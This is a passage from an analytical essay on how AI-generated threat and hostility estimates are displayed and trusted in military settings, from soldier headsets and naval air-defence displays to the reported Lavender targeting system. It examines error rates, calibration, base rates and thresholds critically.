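Soldiers misjudged 48 percent of figures in the 51 percent patterns, about what guessing would produce. They misjudged 30 percent in the 65 percent patterns and 27 percent in the pure ones. Their error rate was 40 percent for figures that started far away and 30 percent for those that started nearby.

Haste seems to have affected the error rate much more than the choice of display did. With the pure patterns, soldiers in the slower 2022 experiment were wrong only 6.6 percent of the time. Gardony and colleagues predicted that the threat estimates would make soldiers more accurate and that the dots would work best, but they found little evidence that either the bar or the dots changed the overall error rate.

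One possible reason is that soldiers answered before the estimate was accurate enough to help. The program made the estimate more accurate and steadier as the figure approached. In the 2022 version, a figure that started 50 metres away took about 16 seconds to reach the soldier, so someone who answered after 3.3 seconds had seen mostly the early, unreliable estimates. The results for the 51 percent patterns fit this explanation. The uniform was almost useless as a clue in those trials, so a good estimate should have helped a great deal, yet soldiers still did little better than chance. Gardony and colleagues do not report how often the estimate pointed to the correct side when soldiers answered, so readers cannot tell whether the advice soldiers disregarded was good.

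### Distant figures in clear uniforms

The displays did seem to matter for one kind of figure, those that started 75 metres away in a pure friendly or enemy pattern. Gardony and colleagues sort the errors by the soldier's answer, so the first number in each row below is the share of "enemy" answers that were given for friendly figures.

| Display | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friendly" answers that were wrong |
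|---|---|---|
| Box only | 18 percent | 38 percent |
| Box and bar | 39 percent | 39 percent |
| Box and dots | 33 percent | 37 percent |

With the plain box, an "enemy" answer was more likely to be correct than a "friendly" one. Soldiers said "enemy" only when they were fairly sure, which Gardony and colleagues call a conservative bias and attribute to military training in avoiding friendly fire. With the bar or the dots, the difference nearly disappeared, though it persisted with all three displays for figures that started 50 metres away. The researchers conclude that soldiers trust their own eyes when they can see well, but trust the software more and drop their usual caution when they can't.

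The same numbers also support a less comfortable description, which is that soldiers with a threat display more often called friends enemies. The published table does not give that rate directly, but one can estimate it, because about half of the figures were enemies. For 100 distant enemies and 100 distant friends in clear uniforms, the error rates imply roughly these results:

| Display | Enemies called "enemy" | Friends called "enemy" |
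|---|---|---|
| Box only | 45 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Box and bar | 61 of 100 | 39 of 100 |
| Box and dots | 58 of 100 | 29 of 100 |

As a check, the same calculation across both distances and all three displays implies that soldiers answered "enemy" about 36 percent of the time for clear uniforms, compared with the reported 34 percent.

On these estimates, the bar led soldiers to recognise 16 more enemies but misidentify 29 more friends. That would be worthwhile only if missing an enemy were at least 1.8 times as bad as shooting a friend. For the dots, the ratio is about 1.4, and few armies would accept either ratio.

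Sensitivity also fell, from about 1.2 with the box to 0.6 with the bar and 0.8 with the dots, so the soldiers seem to have become worse at telling the two sides apart. A greater readiness to say "enemy" therefore does not fully explain the change.

"Trust" is also only one explanation for the additional errors. Soldiers would make more errors if they relied on an early, inaccurate estimate, but also if they found the moving bar distracting or answered sooner because the display seemed conclusive. One could separate these explanations by checking whether the wrong answers matched what the bar showed at that moment, but Gardony and colleagues report no such check.

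The earlier experiment also raises doubts about the supposed habit of caution. In 2022 soldiers called 58 percent of all figures enemies, and they misjudged 31 percent of friends but only 15 percent of enemies. They leaned towards "friendly" only when the uniform was perfectly clear. Soldiers in the 2024 experiment answered "friendly" 59 percent of the time for the 51 percent patterns, where the earlier group had tended to see enemies. If training had produced a fixed habit, both groups should have shown it with the same uniforms. The running score or the time pressure may have changed which answer soldiers treated as safer.

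### How far to trust the 39 percent

The study's main result is a 39 percent error rate for "enemy" answers with the bar, but the paper doesn't give the correct range for it. The range printed beside it, which should contain the true value with 95 percent probability, is 1 to 22 percent. The same range appears in the row for near figures with the plain box, where it fits the estimate of 10 percent, so someone probably copied it into the wrong row. The 39 percent itself is probably what the researchers calculated, because they report no difference between the two kinds of answer with the bar, and the error rate for "friendly" answers was also 39 percent.

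The margin of error on the estimates above would probably be wide. If the trials followed the earlier design, as Gardony and colleagues indicate, each soldier saw only four distant figures in clear uniforms with each display, leaving a little over 100 trials per display after the exclusions. The estimates imply about 29 "enemy" answers with the box, of which 5 were wrong, and about 53 with the bar, of which 21 were wrong, so a handful of different answers would change the share of wrong answers considerably.

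Gardony and colleagues also compare "enemy" with "friendly" answers within each display, and do not report a direct test of the bar against the box. Finding a fairly clear difference between those answers with one display and an unclear difference with another does not establish that the displays differ. The ranges they report for wrong "enemy" answers overlap a good deal, at 6 to 34 percent with the box and 20 to 47 percent with the dots.

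A programming mistake made the response times unreliable by adding a variable delay of about a second for distant figures but not for near ones, so the researchers left the times out of their analysis. Accurate times could have shown whether the bar made soldiers answer too early. It is unclear whether the mistake affected only the clock or also what soldiers saw. If it changed what they saw, it could have influenced their decisions about distant figures, on which the main finding is based.

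Finally, the estimates came from a program that knew the right answer and improved them as the figure came closer, not from real recognition software. Real software might still be wrong at close range, for example about an ally in an unfamiliar uniform, and soldiers who had learned that the bar improves with time would then be most confident in it at that point.

Because of these problems, the result is best treated as a warning that needs a larger test. The Soldier Center does not appear to have published one since.

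### Labels that cadets disregarded

An Australian experiment offers some support for the idea that people rely on their own eyes when the view is good. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 military cadets to protect a reconnaissance team with a remotely controlled gun. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which an unknown person approached or walked past the team. Cadets fired by clicking a mouse. The person might be carrying a rifle or a camera, for instance. Some clips had labels like those object-recognition software produces, and some of those labels were wrong.

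The cadets had orders to identify hostile intent before firing. The labels, whether right or wrong, made no detectable difference to their decisions. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets were confident enough in what they saw to give the labels little weight, but stress that real combat might be different.

People with hopes or fears about such software usually assume that soldiers will pay attention to it, but the cadets here apparently did not. However, these labels named objects, and a cadet who can see a camera learns nothing from the label "camera" and can easily reject the label "rifle". Cadets might have given more weight to an estimate that someone is 70 percent likely to be an enemy, because that is harder to check by looking.

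### What the Army's new headsets may show

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a headset developed by Microsoft, once seemed likely to bring such labels to the infantry. It was meant to show soldiers maps, thermal images and the view from their rifle's sight. The defence company Anduril took over the contract in April 2025. The Army does not intend to test, produce or field any version of the headset, according to the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E, *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*).

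Its replacement is Soldier Borne Mission Command. Army Contracting Command's public request for proposals, *Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)*, describes a "fused digital awareness system" that must work with the Army's existing tactical map software. It mentions neither threat labels nor probabilities, but the Army shares the detailed requirements only with approved companies. Janes reports that the Army expects the system to help soldiers identify and eliminate potential threats in good time. Software could support that aim by labelling people, or merely by giving soldiers a better picture and a shared map.

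Several companies are building prototypes. The Army chose a team led by Anduril and the start-up Rivet in September 2025, according to Defense Daily's *Anduril Unveils EagleEye AI-Powered Headsets, Building Variant For Army’s SBMC Program*. Anduril has since built hundreds of headsets and tested equipment with the 75th Ranger Regiment. Defense Daily's *Anduril Details Upgraded Tech For SBMC Phase 2* reports that tests of an upgraded version should begin in early 2027 and that the Army may reduce the number of suppliers in 2028.

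Rivet has delivered 70 pairs of smart glasses, according to Military Times' *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (2026). The glasses were first meant to give infantry information for targeting and navigation. Rivet's chief executive, Dave Marra, also wants soldiers to use them to direct drones in ordinary language. In Marra's example, a soldier tells a drone that there is a target over a hill and asks for video of it. The word "target" could act as a hostility label before the drone has filmed anything, as it might on the map that the Army's squad drones use.

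A third company, Elbit America, announced a $120.5 million contract in March 2026. Taylor (2026), in *Soldier Borne Mission Command system to be developed for U.S. Army*, reports that its system will share "threat data" among connected soldiers. Elbit's announcement does not specify whether that means a position, a type of object or an estimate of hostility. If the data includes hostility estimates, one headset's mistake about a distant figure could be shown to a whole squad.

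## Threat estimates on command displays and shared maps

Operators in a command post watch many objects at once and rarely see any of them directly, so they rely on software more than a soldier with a headset does. The US Navy began studying how to display threats to operators after two disasters in the Persian Gulf. In 1987 the crew of the frigate USS Stark failed to recognise an Iraqi aircraft as a threat, and the aircraft's missiles killed 37 sailors. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board.

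The crew of the Vincennes had the data they needed to see that the airliner was climbing. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's computers had recorded the climb while crew members reported that the plane was descending towards them. The investigators suspected that the crew, convinced that the plane was an Iranian fighter, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. A display that made contrary evidence harder to overlook might have prevented this, though a better radar would not have.

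The Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. One of its prototypes listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of an aircraft. Experienced personnel found the software's method of ranking threats too simple, so researchers studied how skilled crews rank them. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarised the results.

### How crews judge an aircraft

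The researchers studied Navy personnel who had spent an average of three and a half years at sea in air-defence roles. The personnel drew on 18 cues in total but typically used 6 to 13 for any one aircraft. The six most important were the aircraft's likely country of origin, its response to an electronic identification query, intelligence reports, altitude, distance from a commercial airway and radar emissions.

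Crews first formed a hypothesis about the type of aircraft, such as an airliner, rather than simply adding up the cues. The hypothesis determined which cues they checked and what values they expected. An aircraft that behaved as expected received a lower threat rating. When data didn't fit the hypothesis, crews explained the discrepancy away in about 36 percent of cases, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone switched to a different hypothesis.

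Liebhaber and Feher's model copies this process. It starts with a baseline rating for the supposed type of aircraft and checks the six main cues. Each cue's value moves the rating up or down on a scale from 1 to 7. Near a coast, for example, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 and a speed of 500 knots adds 1.8. If all six cues are as expected, the model stops. Otherwise it goes on to the less important cues until the aircraft fits the supposed type again or no cues remain.

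The model's ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced people. Judging by the reported significance level, the comparison covered only about ten aircraft, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. More importantly, the model could agree with experts and still be wrong. The experts held on to their first hypothesis, as the crew of the Vincennes apparently did, and software that imitates them may repeat that mistake.

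A threat rating also differs from a probability of hostility because it reflects how dangerous an aircraft would be. The cues include whether the aircraft is close enough to use its weapons and whether friendly ships are nearby to help. An aircraft known to be hostile could therefore get a low rating because it is far away, and an airliner that strays towards the ship could get a high one. An operator would be wrong to read "high threat" as "probably hostile".

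### Showing the evidence behind a rating

Air-defence officers told Liebhaber and Feher that they had less confidence in a number, because it suggested a precision that a subjective rating lacks. Liebhaber and Feher therefore recommend a graphic with the words "high", "medium" or "low". They also cite experiments in which graphics led to less biased judgements and less risk-taking than numbers did. The officers' objection applies well to a rating built from expert opinion, but less so to a calibrated probability, whose precision one can check against outcomes.

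The most useful part of the proposal is a window that opens when an operator selects an aircraft. It lists every cue the software used, in order of importance, along with its value. A bar on the left shows how much that value raised the threat rating, and a bar on the right shows how much it lowered it. The window also shows the rating's history. On the Vincennes, seeing the plane's climb listed with a bar on the right might have made someone question the reports that it was descending.

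A window like this would also help the soldier with the 59 percent label, because a long bar next to "appearance" would warn him not to count the men's clothing twice.

Liebhaber and Feher also want a separate list that ranks all aircraft from most to least threatening, so the crew would not have to keep one by hand on a whiteboard. But such a list would put an aircraft at the top even when every aircraft in the area is harmless. The researchers had not tested the display with users and wrote that a usability study was still needed.

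Army researchers Chen, Procci and colleagues later argued in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014) that an interface should show what the software proposes, why, and what it expects to happen, including the uncertainty. They stress that this information should lower users' trust when it shows that a system is unreliable. Because it takes time to read, they suggest that the proposal and its expected outcome may be enough in urgent situations. For a decision to shoot, that would leave out the reasons, which an operator needs to spot a mistake like the one on the Vincennes.

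### From a probability to a category

Most command displays show a category instead of a rating. The US standard for map symbols, MIL-STD-2525, and its NATO counterpart use seven main identities:

| Identity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has evaluated the object yet |
| Unknown | Someone has evaluated it but could not identify it |
| Assumed friend | Its characteristics, behaviour or origin suggest a friend |
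| Friend | It belongs to friendly forces |
| Neutral | It neither supports nor opposes friendly forces |
| Suspect | Its characteristics, behaviour or origin suggest that it may be hostile |
| Hostile | Its characteristics, behaviour or origin indicate a threat |

Each identity has its own symbol frame, such as blue for a friend and a red diamond for a hostile object. Davidson and Wetzel wrote guidance for the US Navy on using the symbols on ships' displays. Permission to attack depends on the rules of engagement, so a hostile symbol alone is not enough.

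NATO has a standard procedure, the Identification Data Combining Process, for turning sensor reports into one of these identities. In outline, it uses Bayes' rule to combine reports from different sources with a prior estimate of how common friendly, neutral and enemy objects are. It then converts the resulting probabilities into an identity, using criteria that commanders set in advance.

Suppose 1,000 aircraft pass through an area, of which 200 are friendly, 700 neutral and 100 enemy. One aircraft gives no valid reply to a military identification query and is flying outside the commercial airways. If a tenth of friendly aircraft and all neutral and enemy aircraft give no valid reply, 20 friendly, 700 neutral and 100 enemy aircraft remain. If 30 percent of the remaining friendly aircraft, 5 percent of the neutral and 60 percent of the enemy fly outside the airways, that leaves 6 friendly,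 35 neutral and 60 enemy aircraft. The probability that this aircraft is an enemy is 60/101, or about 59 percent.

The symbol on the screen depends on the thresholds. If "suspect" starts at 50 percent and "hostile" at 90, the aircraft is labeled "suspect". The symbol doesn't show the operator that, if the aircraft isn't hostile, it is more likely to be neutral (35 percent) than friendly (6 percent). This matters for the operator's next step, because a radio call on a civilian frequency could identify the aircraft if it is an airliner.

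The category "unknown" leaves out even more information, because it covers both objects the sensors have collected almost nothing about and objects for which they have collected a lot of conflicting evidence. Another look could settle the first case but may only add to the conflict in the second.

### Recording ignorance separately

*A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (Farrell, 2022), from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, describes a method that distinguishes these situations. It uses belief functions, which can assign part of the evidence to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. Farrell's examples concern types of object, such as military and civilian aircraft, but the method works the same way for hostility.

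Suppose the software has evidence worth 0.30 that a group is hostile and 0.12 that it is harmless. It leaves the other 0.58 uncommitted, meaning that this share supports "hostile or harmless" without favouring either. When someone has to make a decision, the method splits the uncommitted share evenly:

$$P(\text{hostile}) = 0.30 + \frac{0.58}{2} = 0.59$$

A second group might have evidence worth 0.59 for hostile, 0.41 for harmless and nothing uncommitted. Its label is also 59 percent. But the software knows little about the first group and a good deal about the second, and a new report affects them differently. In the table below, the new report puts 0.5 on one answer and leaves 0.5 uncommitted:

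| Hostile | Harmless | Uncommitted | Label now | After a report of "hostile" | After a report of "harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 59 percent | 78 percent | 35 percent |
| 0.59 | 0.41 | 0 | 59 percent | 74 percent | 42 percent |

The label based on less evidence moves further in both directions, so another look at the first group is worth more.

The even split amounts to assuming that half of all groups are hostile. If the software has no evidence about a group, the even split produces a 50 percent label, even on a market road where 2 percent of groups are hostile. In a district where 14 percent of groups are hostile, dividing the uncommitted 0.58 in that proportion would lower the 59 percent label to 38 percent.

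The result also depends on how many categories the designer chose. If the software replaces "harmless" with "civilian" and "friend", it splits the 0.58 three ways and the label falls from 59 to 49 percent, without any new information about the group. With a threshold of 50 percent, that choice alone would determine whether a suspect symbol appears.

### Conflicting evidence and crossing tracks

Farrell's method also allows for none of the listed answers being right. He illustrates this with a well-known puzzle about two doctors. One is 99 percent sure that a patient has migraine, the other is 99 percent sure that it is allergies, and each gives a stroke a 1 percent chance. Ordinary methods of combining the evidence give a stroke a probability of 100 percent, because it is the only diagnosis that neither doctor excluded. Farrell's method gives a stroke 0.01 percent and "something else" 99.99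 percent. In a military version, one sensor might indicate a tank and another a bus, when the vehicle is really a crane.

But the warning can disappear at the last step. To produce a probability for a decision, the method removes the "something else" share and scales up the rest, so the probability of a stroke goes back to 100 percent. Unless the operator can see the amount of conflict next to the probability, the screen could show certainty when the sources flatly contradict each other.

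The method is more clearly useful when two objects come too close together for the tracking software to tell them apart. Suppose one ship is 90 percent likely to be an adversary and another is 90 percent likely to be civilian, and their tracks cross. In the two older approaches Farrell describes, the software either marks both ships as unknown and loses what it had learned, or keeps both labels, with an even chance that they are now on the wrong ships. His method gives both ships the same estimate, with 0.09 for adversary, 0.09 for civilian and 0.82 uncommitted. Each ship then has a 50 percent probability of being an adversary, but the software still records that the pair probably includes one of each. If a later sighting indicates that one ship is civilian, its estimate returns to 90 percent civilian.

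Late intelligence can change the estimate for an object that nobody has observed again. In another of Farrell's examples, an image taken at minute 70 arrives at minute 150, after two tracks merged at minute 140. The software attaches the image to the track it belonged to at minute 70 and recalculates everything since, including the merger, so the estimate for the second object changes too. The change is correct, but without an explanation an operator may think that the software has received new evidence about that object.

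*A Target Classification Decision Aid* (Mansell, 2013) describes Horizon, a prototype from the late 1990s that helped a submarine's sonar team classify ships. For each possible answer, its display showed the evidence for and against it and the amount that was uncommitted. It also highlighted the report with the most influence on the result, and the operator could remove that report and recalculate. For the 59 percent label, such a display would immediately show whether the estimate depended entirely on a single informant.

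Horizon also reduced the weight of less reliable sources, by 20 percent for a "probable" source and 40 percent for a "possible" one. This could make results inconclusive, in which case Mansell suggests training operators to repeat the calculation without the reduction. That seems unwise for a decision about hostility, because an inconclusive answer may be the right one when the sources are doubtful. The second calculation gets a clearer answer only by treating the sources as more reliable than they are. Mansell had tried the program only on a limited set of artificial data.

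### Labels on a shared map

The Navy's window opens only when an operator selects an aircraft. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) tested how much uncertainty should be visible all the time, using a desktop version of the Tactical Assault Kit, the map software that the Army's squad drones also use. The researchers used a military simulation to fill the map with a changing scenario in which aided target recognition had identified possible targets. They paused the scenario at decision points to assess the users' situation awareness, meaning how well they understood what was happening and what might happen next.

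In one design, a label next to each target always showed how certain the identification was. In the other, users saw a dot and had to hover over it for the details. Users had the highest situation awareness with the labels. This is plausible because a user who already believes a target is hostile has little reason to hover over it, even though that is the user who most needs to see the uncertainty.

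The researchers acknowledge that their sample of users was small and that they compared only two ways of showing uncertainty. The advantage might shrink on a crowded map, where dozens of labels overlap. Better awareness also does not guarantee better decisions, since users can know every probability on the map and still trust one that is wrong. For now, the study supports a modest design rule of keeping the probability visible and putting the supporting evidence one click away.

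Sharing a map can also cause the same observation to be counted twice. A squad's drone might report a group as 59 percent likely to be hostile, and headquarters might add that report to its own assessment and send the result back to the squad's map. If the squad leader or the software treats this as a second source, the estimated probability rises although nobody has looked at the group again. Mansell's program relied on its operator to notice when two reports came from the same observation, and he admitted that this is often difficult with intelligence reports. A shared map could help by showing where each estimate came from and when someone last observed the group.

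### Recognising a tank and judging intent

A commander also has to decide whether to believe the labels on the map. In *Fighting with Data*, a study for the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) argues that the software's record can justify trust in only some of them. If software identifies a tank, people can check the image, and over time its past accuracy becomes a good reason to trust it. Pfaff considers measures of past accuracy "least helpful" when software predicts events or assesses what an enemy intends. Nobody can check those answers in advance, and they may remain disputed afterwards. A failed plan may still have been the best one available, and a successful one may have rested on a chance pattern in the data.

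Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as identifying a type of vehicle, has a right answer that more data can help find. A mystery, such as whether an enemy is preparing a feint, involves deception and changing plans, and more data may not resolve it. Pfaff would leave mysteries to human judgement and use software to suggest possibilities and flag contradictions.

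A hostility label can combine an estimate of whether people belong to an armed group with an estimate of whether they intend to attack. Whether three men belong to an armed group is a fact about the present, even if it is hard to discover, but they may not have decided yet whether to attack the platoon. Software could combine both questions into one figure of 59 percent. If the software has an excellent record of recognising rifles, a commander might wrongly trust its estimate of intent as well.

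Pfaff slightly overstates the argument, because estimates of intent can be well or badly calibrated too. If groups with a 59 percent label attacked only 20 percent of the time, the labels would be badly calibrated, whether or not anyone could explain a particular group's intentions. Calibration is hard to check here because too few cases have known outcomes.

Pfaff proposes judging the whole arrangement of people, software and data by how well it fits its surroundings, rather than by past accuracy alone. One test is whether it helps a staff form plausible explanations and learn from feedback. This is a sensible way to judge a headquarters, but it doesn't help much with a particular label, because a staff can reason well and adapt quickly and still not know whether the three men are hostile.

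### A fighter jet and a missile-warning request

Two projects from 2026 bring machine identification into settings where people have even less time to decide. In February, Lockheed Martin announced a test flight of an F-35 fighter, called Project Overwatch, at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. According to the company, it was the first time an AI model had produced its own combat identification on a pilot's display in flight. The model resolved ambiguities among emitters (sources of signals, such as radars). The Jerusalem Post reports that the pilot would still review the AI's summary and take full responsibility for the final decision.

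Identifying a radar is closer to Pfaff's puzzles than to his mysteries. The radar can indicate the type of aircraft carrying it but not what the pilot intends, and in some wars both sides fly the same types. Identification is also hard because countries hide what their aircraft can do. Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026) notes that the resulting lack of good training data can make AI identification systems unreliable. Farrell's "something else" category would be useful for unfamiliar radars.

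In September the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, asked companies for software to track missile and space threats. Defense News reports that the software should combine video, satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, and display results within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably within two. It should also produce "confidence-scored alerts" for analysts, for people supervising an automated process, or for fully automated workflows.

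Such scores are easier to check in missile warning than on a patrol, because people usually find out within minutes whether a missile was really on its way. Developers can then compare the scores with what happened, though real attacks are rare and tests may not resemble them. The requirements that Defense News quotes call for better speed and accuracy than existing systems but do not mention calibration.

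Calibration matters most for automated workflows. An analyst who sees a score of 59 percent can ask what it is based on or wait for data from another radar. A program just compares the score with a threshold and carries out the next step, so the only human judgement about that uncertainty was made when somebody set the threshold.

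## Lavender and scores attached to named people

Lavender, an Israeli military system, reportedly rated people from their records, whether or not anyone was watching them, whereas command displays label whatever the sensors are following at the moment. +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, published Yuval Abraham's investigation of the system, *‘Lavender’*, in April 2024. He based it on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war in Gaza.

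The article names none of them, and most of what the public knows about Lavender's use in the war comes from their testimony. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) draws on the same interviews, which Abraham shared before publication, so it isn't independent confirmation. In GIJN's *+972 and Local Call*, Abraham says that some of his sources are whistleblowers and others talk openly because they think the war justifies everything Israel has done. Officers who defend the strikes have little reason to exaggerate how carelessly the army chose its targets, so their testimony is especially credible where it matches the critics'.

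### What the officers described

According to the officers, Lavender drew on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost every one of them a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned the characteristics of known operatives and looked for those characteristics in everyone else.

Nobody outside the military knows exactly which characteristics Lavender used. Descriptions of the system often give three examples: sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house frequently. These come from a 2021 book on building a "target machine", which doesn't mention Lavender. Abraham identifies the book's author as the commander of Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that developed the system. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and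 the Law of Targeting*, adds that the military lists intercepted signals, geospatial data, human informants and open sources as the basis for its recommendations. She thinks facial recognition may be another input. Face matches are probabilistic, so a mistaken one could raise the wrong person's rating.

A source who had worked with the data science team said the training examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Software trained this way will treat a rescue worker's pattern of calls as a sign of militancy. The officers said Lavender sometimes marked police and rescue workers, as well as militants' relatives, people who shared an operative's name and nickname, and people using a phone an operative had once owned.

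In earlier wars, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and analysts cross-checked the evidence on each of a few dozen names. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, but it had not routinely tracked junior members. Four of the officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and concluded that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

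One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and checked only that the target was a man, usually from the voice. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. An estimate of harm to bystanders still followed. But checking the target's sex catches only women marked by mistake. If 10 of 100 marked people are not militants and 3 of those 10 are women, the check raises the list's accuracy from 90 to about 93 percent and leaves all 7 civilian men on it.

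Another officer defended the practice by saying that an army at war has no time to investigate every junior militant. Twenty seconds for each of 37,000 names comes to about 206 hours, or five weeks' work for one person. At an hour per name, 100 analysts working ten hours a day would have needed 37 days. That would be a heavy burden in wartime but possible for a large intelligence service, so the 20 seconds partly reflect how little the army thought a junior target was worth.

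The officers disagreed about how long this lasted. One said that mass strikes on junior militants took place only in the first week or two. Another said that the army added tens of thousands of names to its tracking software some weeks later, once ground troops had entered Gaza. It is therefore unclear how many of the 37,000 the army attacked.

### The military's response

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, and not a list of confirmed operatives whom it may attack. The IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. In a longer paper published in June, the IDF (2024) listed Lavender among its tools and objected that the press reports relied on unidentified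 sources.

The military's account is partly compatible with the officers' testimony. A database can contain a column of ratings, and directives can require a careful examination that officers under pressure skip. The denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with a lecture given at Tel Aviv University in 2023, before the war. The head of Unit 8200's AI centre, introduced as "Col. Yoav", described software that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, that it had used the software in Gaza in 2021, and that humans made the final decisions. The lecture supports the officers' account of how the technology works, but it can't confirm how they used it after October 2023.

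Research from 2025 and 2026 has not settled the dispute. Andersin writes that the reporting remains very limited and hard to verify. Sylvia (2025) describes Lavender as an aid to building profiles of human targets, which the military then analyses before any strike. This description is closer to the official account but doesn't indicate how thorough the analysis was. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that debates about military software should specify the system and its use, because criticism of one system may not apply to another. By that standard, it matters more whether Lavender rated people, who set the threshold and what an analyst had to do before a strike than whether the system counts as "AI" or "a database".

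### What 90 percent accuracy covers

The sample's 90 percent is the share of marked people who turned out to be affiliated with Hamas, so it already reflects how common militants are in Gaza and needs no correction for the base rate. At that rate, about 3,700 of 37,000 people would have had no such affiliation. If the sample contained 300 names, the true accuracy could be between about 87 and 93 percent from sampling error alone.

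A more serious uncertainty is what the checkers counted as correct. The sources say they tested for "affiliation with Hamas", which ran Gaza's government as well as its own military wing. If the checkers counted police officers as correct, the list could be 90 percent accurate at identifying people affiliated with Hamas but considerably less accurate at identifying fighters. The checkers may also have relied on the same intercepts as the software, and so repeated some of its mistakes.

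The number of people marked is also a reason to doubt that the list was 90 percent accurate. According to the Guardian, US and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 members. Ninety percent of the 37,000 people marked is 33,300, which exceeds the higher estimate, and no real list would include every member. Islamic Jihad's fighters may account for the difference, or the estimates may have been too low. Otherwise, by the time the list reached 37,000, either the definition of a militant had widened or the list was less than 90 percent accurate.

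### A threshold that moved

B. said the number of marked people changed constantly because it depended on "where you set the bar" for a Hamas operative. On days when too few targets scored above the usual threshold, his unit attacked at a lower threshold, and commanders shouted at officers to produce more targets. When the definition of an operative was broader, the software marked police and civil defence workers.

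A sample taken at one threshold doesn't show how accurate the list is at another. The figures below are invented, but they show what can happen:

| Rating | People in this range | Militants among them | Accuracy of the whole list if the threshold is the bottom of this range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 to 100 | 10,000 | 96 percent | 96 percent |
| 85 to 94 | 12,000 | 85 percent | 90 percent |
| 75 to 84 | 15,000 | 50 percent | 74 percent |

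With a threshold of 85, the list contains 22,000 people, and a random sample would show it to be 90 percent accurate. Lowering the threshold to 75 adds 15,000 people, half of them not militants. The number of people wrongly on the list rises from 2,200 to 9,700, but officers may still believe the list is 90 percent accurate.

The list also omits differences in the ratings. At a threshold of 85, a person rated 86 and a person rated 99 are both "marked", although in the example the lower range has nearly four times the share of mistakes. An officer with 20 seconds for each name could use the rating to decide which names need longer. The officers' accounts don't indicate whether the rating stayed visible after the threshold was applied.

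A force with few aircraft can reasonably start with the highest ratings and lower the threshold as aircraft become available. But the lowest defensible threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, even when targets run short, and B. mentioned no minimum.

### A rating that follows a person

The 59 percent label on the three men expires when they leave the trail, and their behavior can change it. A Lavender rating was attached to a named person and stayed with them at home. It estimated the person's status as a member of an armed group, not whether they were doing anything dangerous, so a militant asleep in bed would have the same rating as one firing a rocket.

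The IDF regards membership of an organised armed group as enough to make someone a lawful target, so a lasting rating makes sense for its purposes. But people can leave a group, and their old calls and contacts remain in the records. One officer asked whether a person who had left Hamas still counted as an operative. The person being rated also doesn't know about the rating, so they can't correct it.

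To attack someone on the list, the army had to connect the name with a phone and the phone with a house. Software called Where's Daddy? alerted officers when a marked person seemed to have entered the family home. Either connection could be wrong. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger. Another officer described a target whose home the army bombed at 3 a.m. after locating him there at 8 p.m. By then he had moved his family elsewhere, and two other families with children were in the building.

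These errors multiply. Suppose that a marked person is 90 percent likely to be a militant, that the phone is 90 percent likely to be with him, and that he is 80 percent likely to be in the house when the bomb falls. If the three are independent, the chance that the strike hits a militant it was aimed at is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \approx 0.65$$

The last two figures are invented, and the hand-checked sample may already have caught some of the phone errors. But a test of whether names belong on a list can't measure whether the right person is in the house hours later.

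### Small error rates in large populations

Slides published in 2015 describe SKYNET, a programme in which the US National Security Agency applied a classifier to the phone records of millions of people in Pakistan. In *Predicting Enemies*, a 2018 law review article, Ashley Deeks writes that the agency used phone contacts to find people closely connected to al-Qaeda, because these people might have useful intelligence.

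Such a search looks for very few people in a very large population. Suppose, with round numbers chosen for illustration, that a classifier examines 50 million phone users, of whom 5,000 work for the group in question, and that it finds half of those 5,000. The table shows how many innocent people it flags at different false-alarm rates:

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Number of innocent people flagged | Number of members flagged | Share of flagged people who are members |
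|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.5 percent |
| 0.2 percent | 100,000 | 2,500 | 2.4 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 5,000 | 2,500 | 33 percent |
| 0.0005 percent | 250 | 2,500 | 91 percent |

A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.2 percent flags 40 innocent people for every member, even though it correctly clears 998 of every 1,000 innocent people. Even at 0.01 percent, two-thirds of the people it flags are innocent. For about 90 percent of the people on the list to be members, the classifier could wrongly flag only one innocent person in 200,000.

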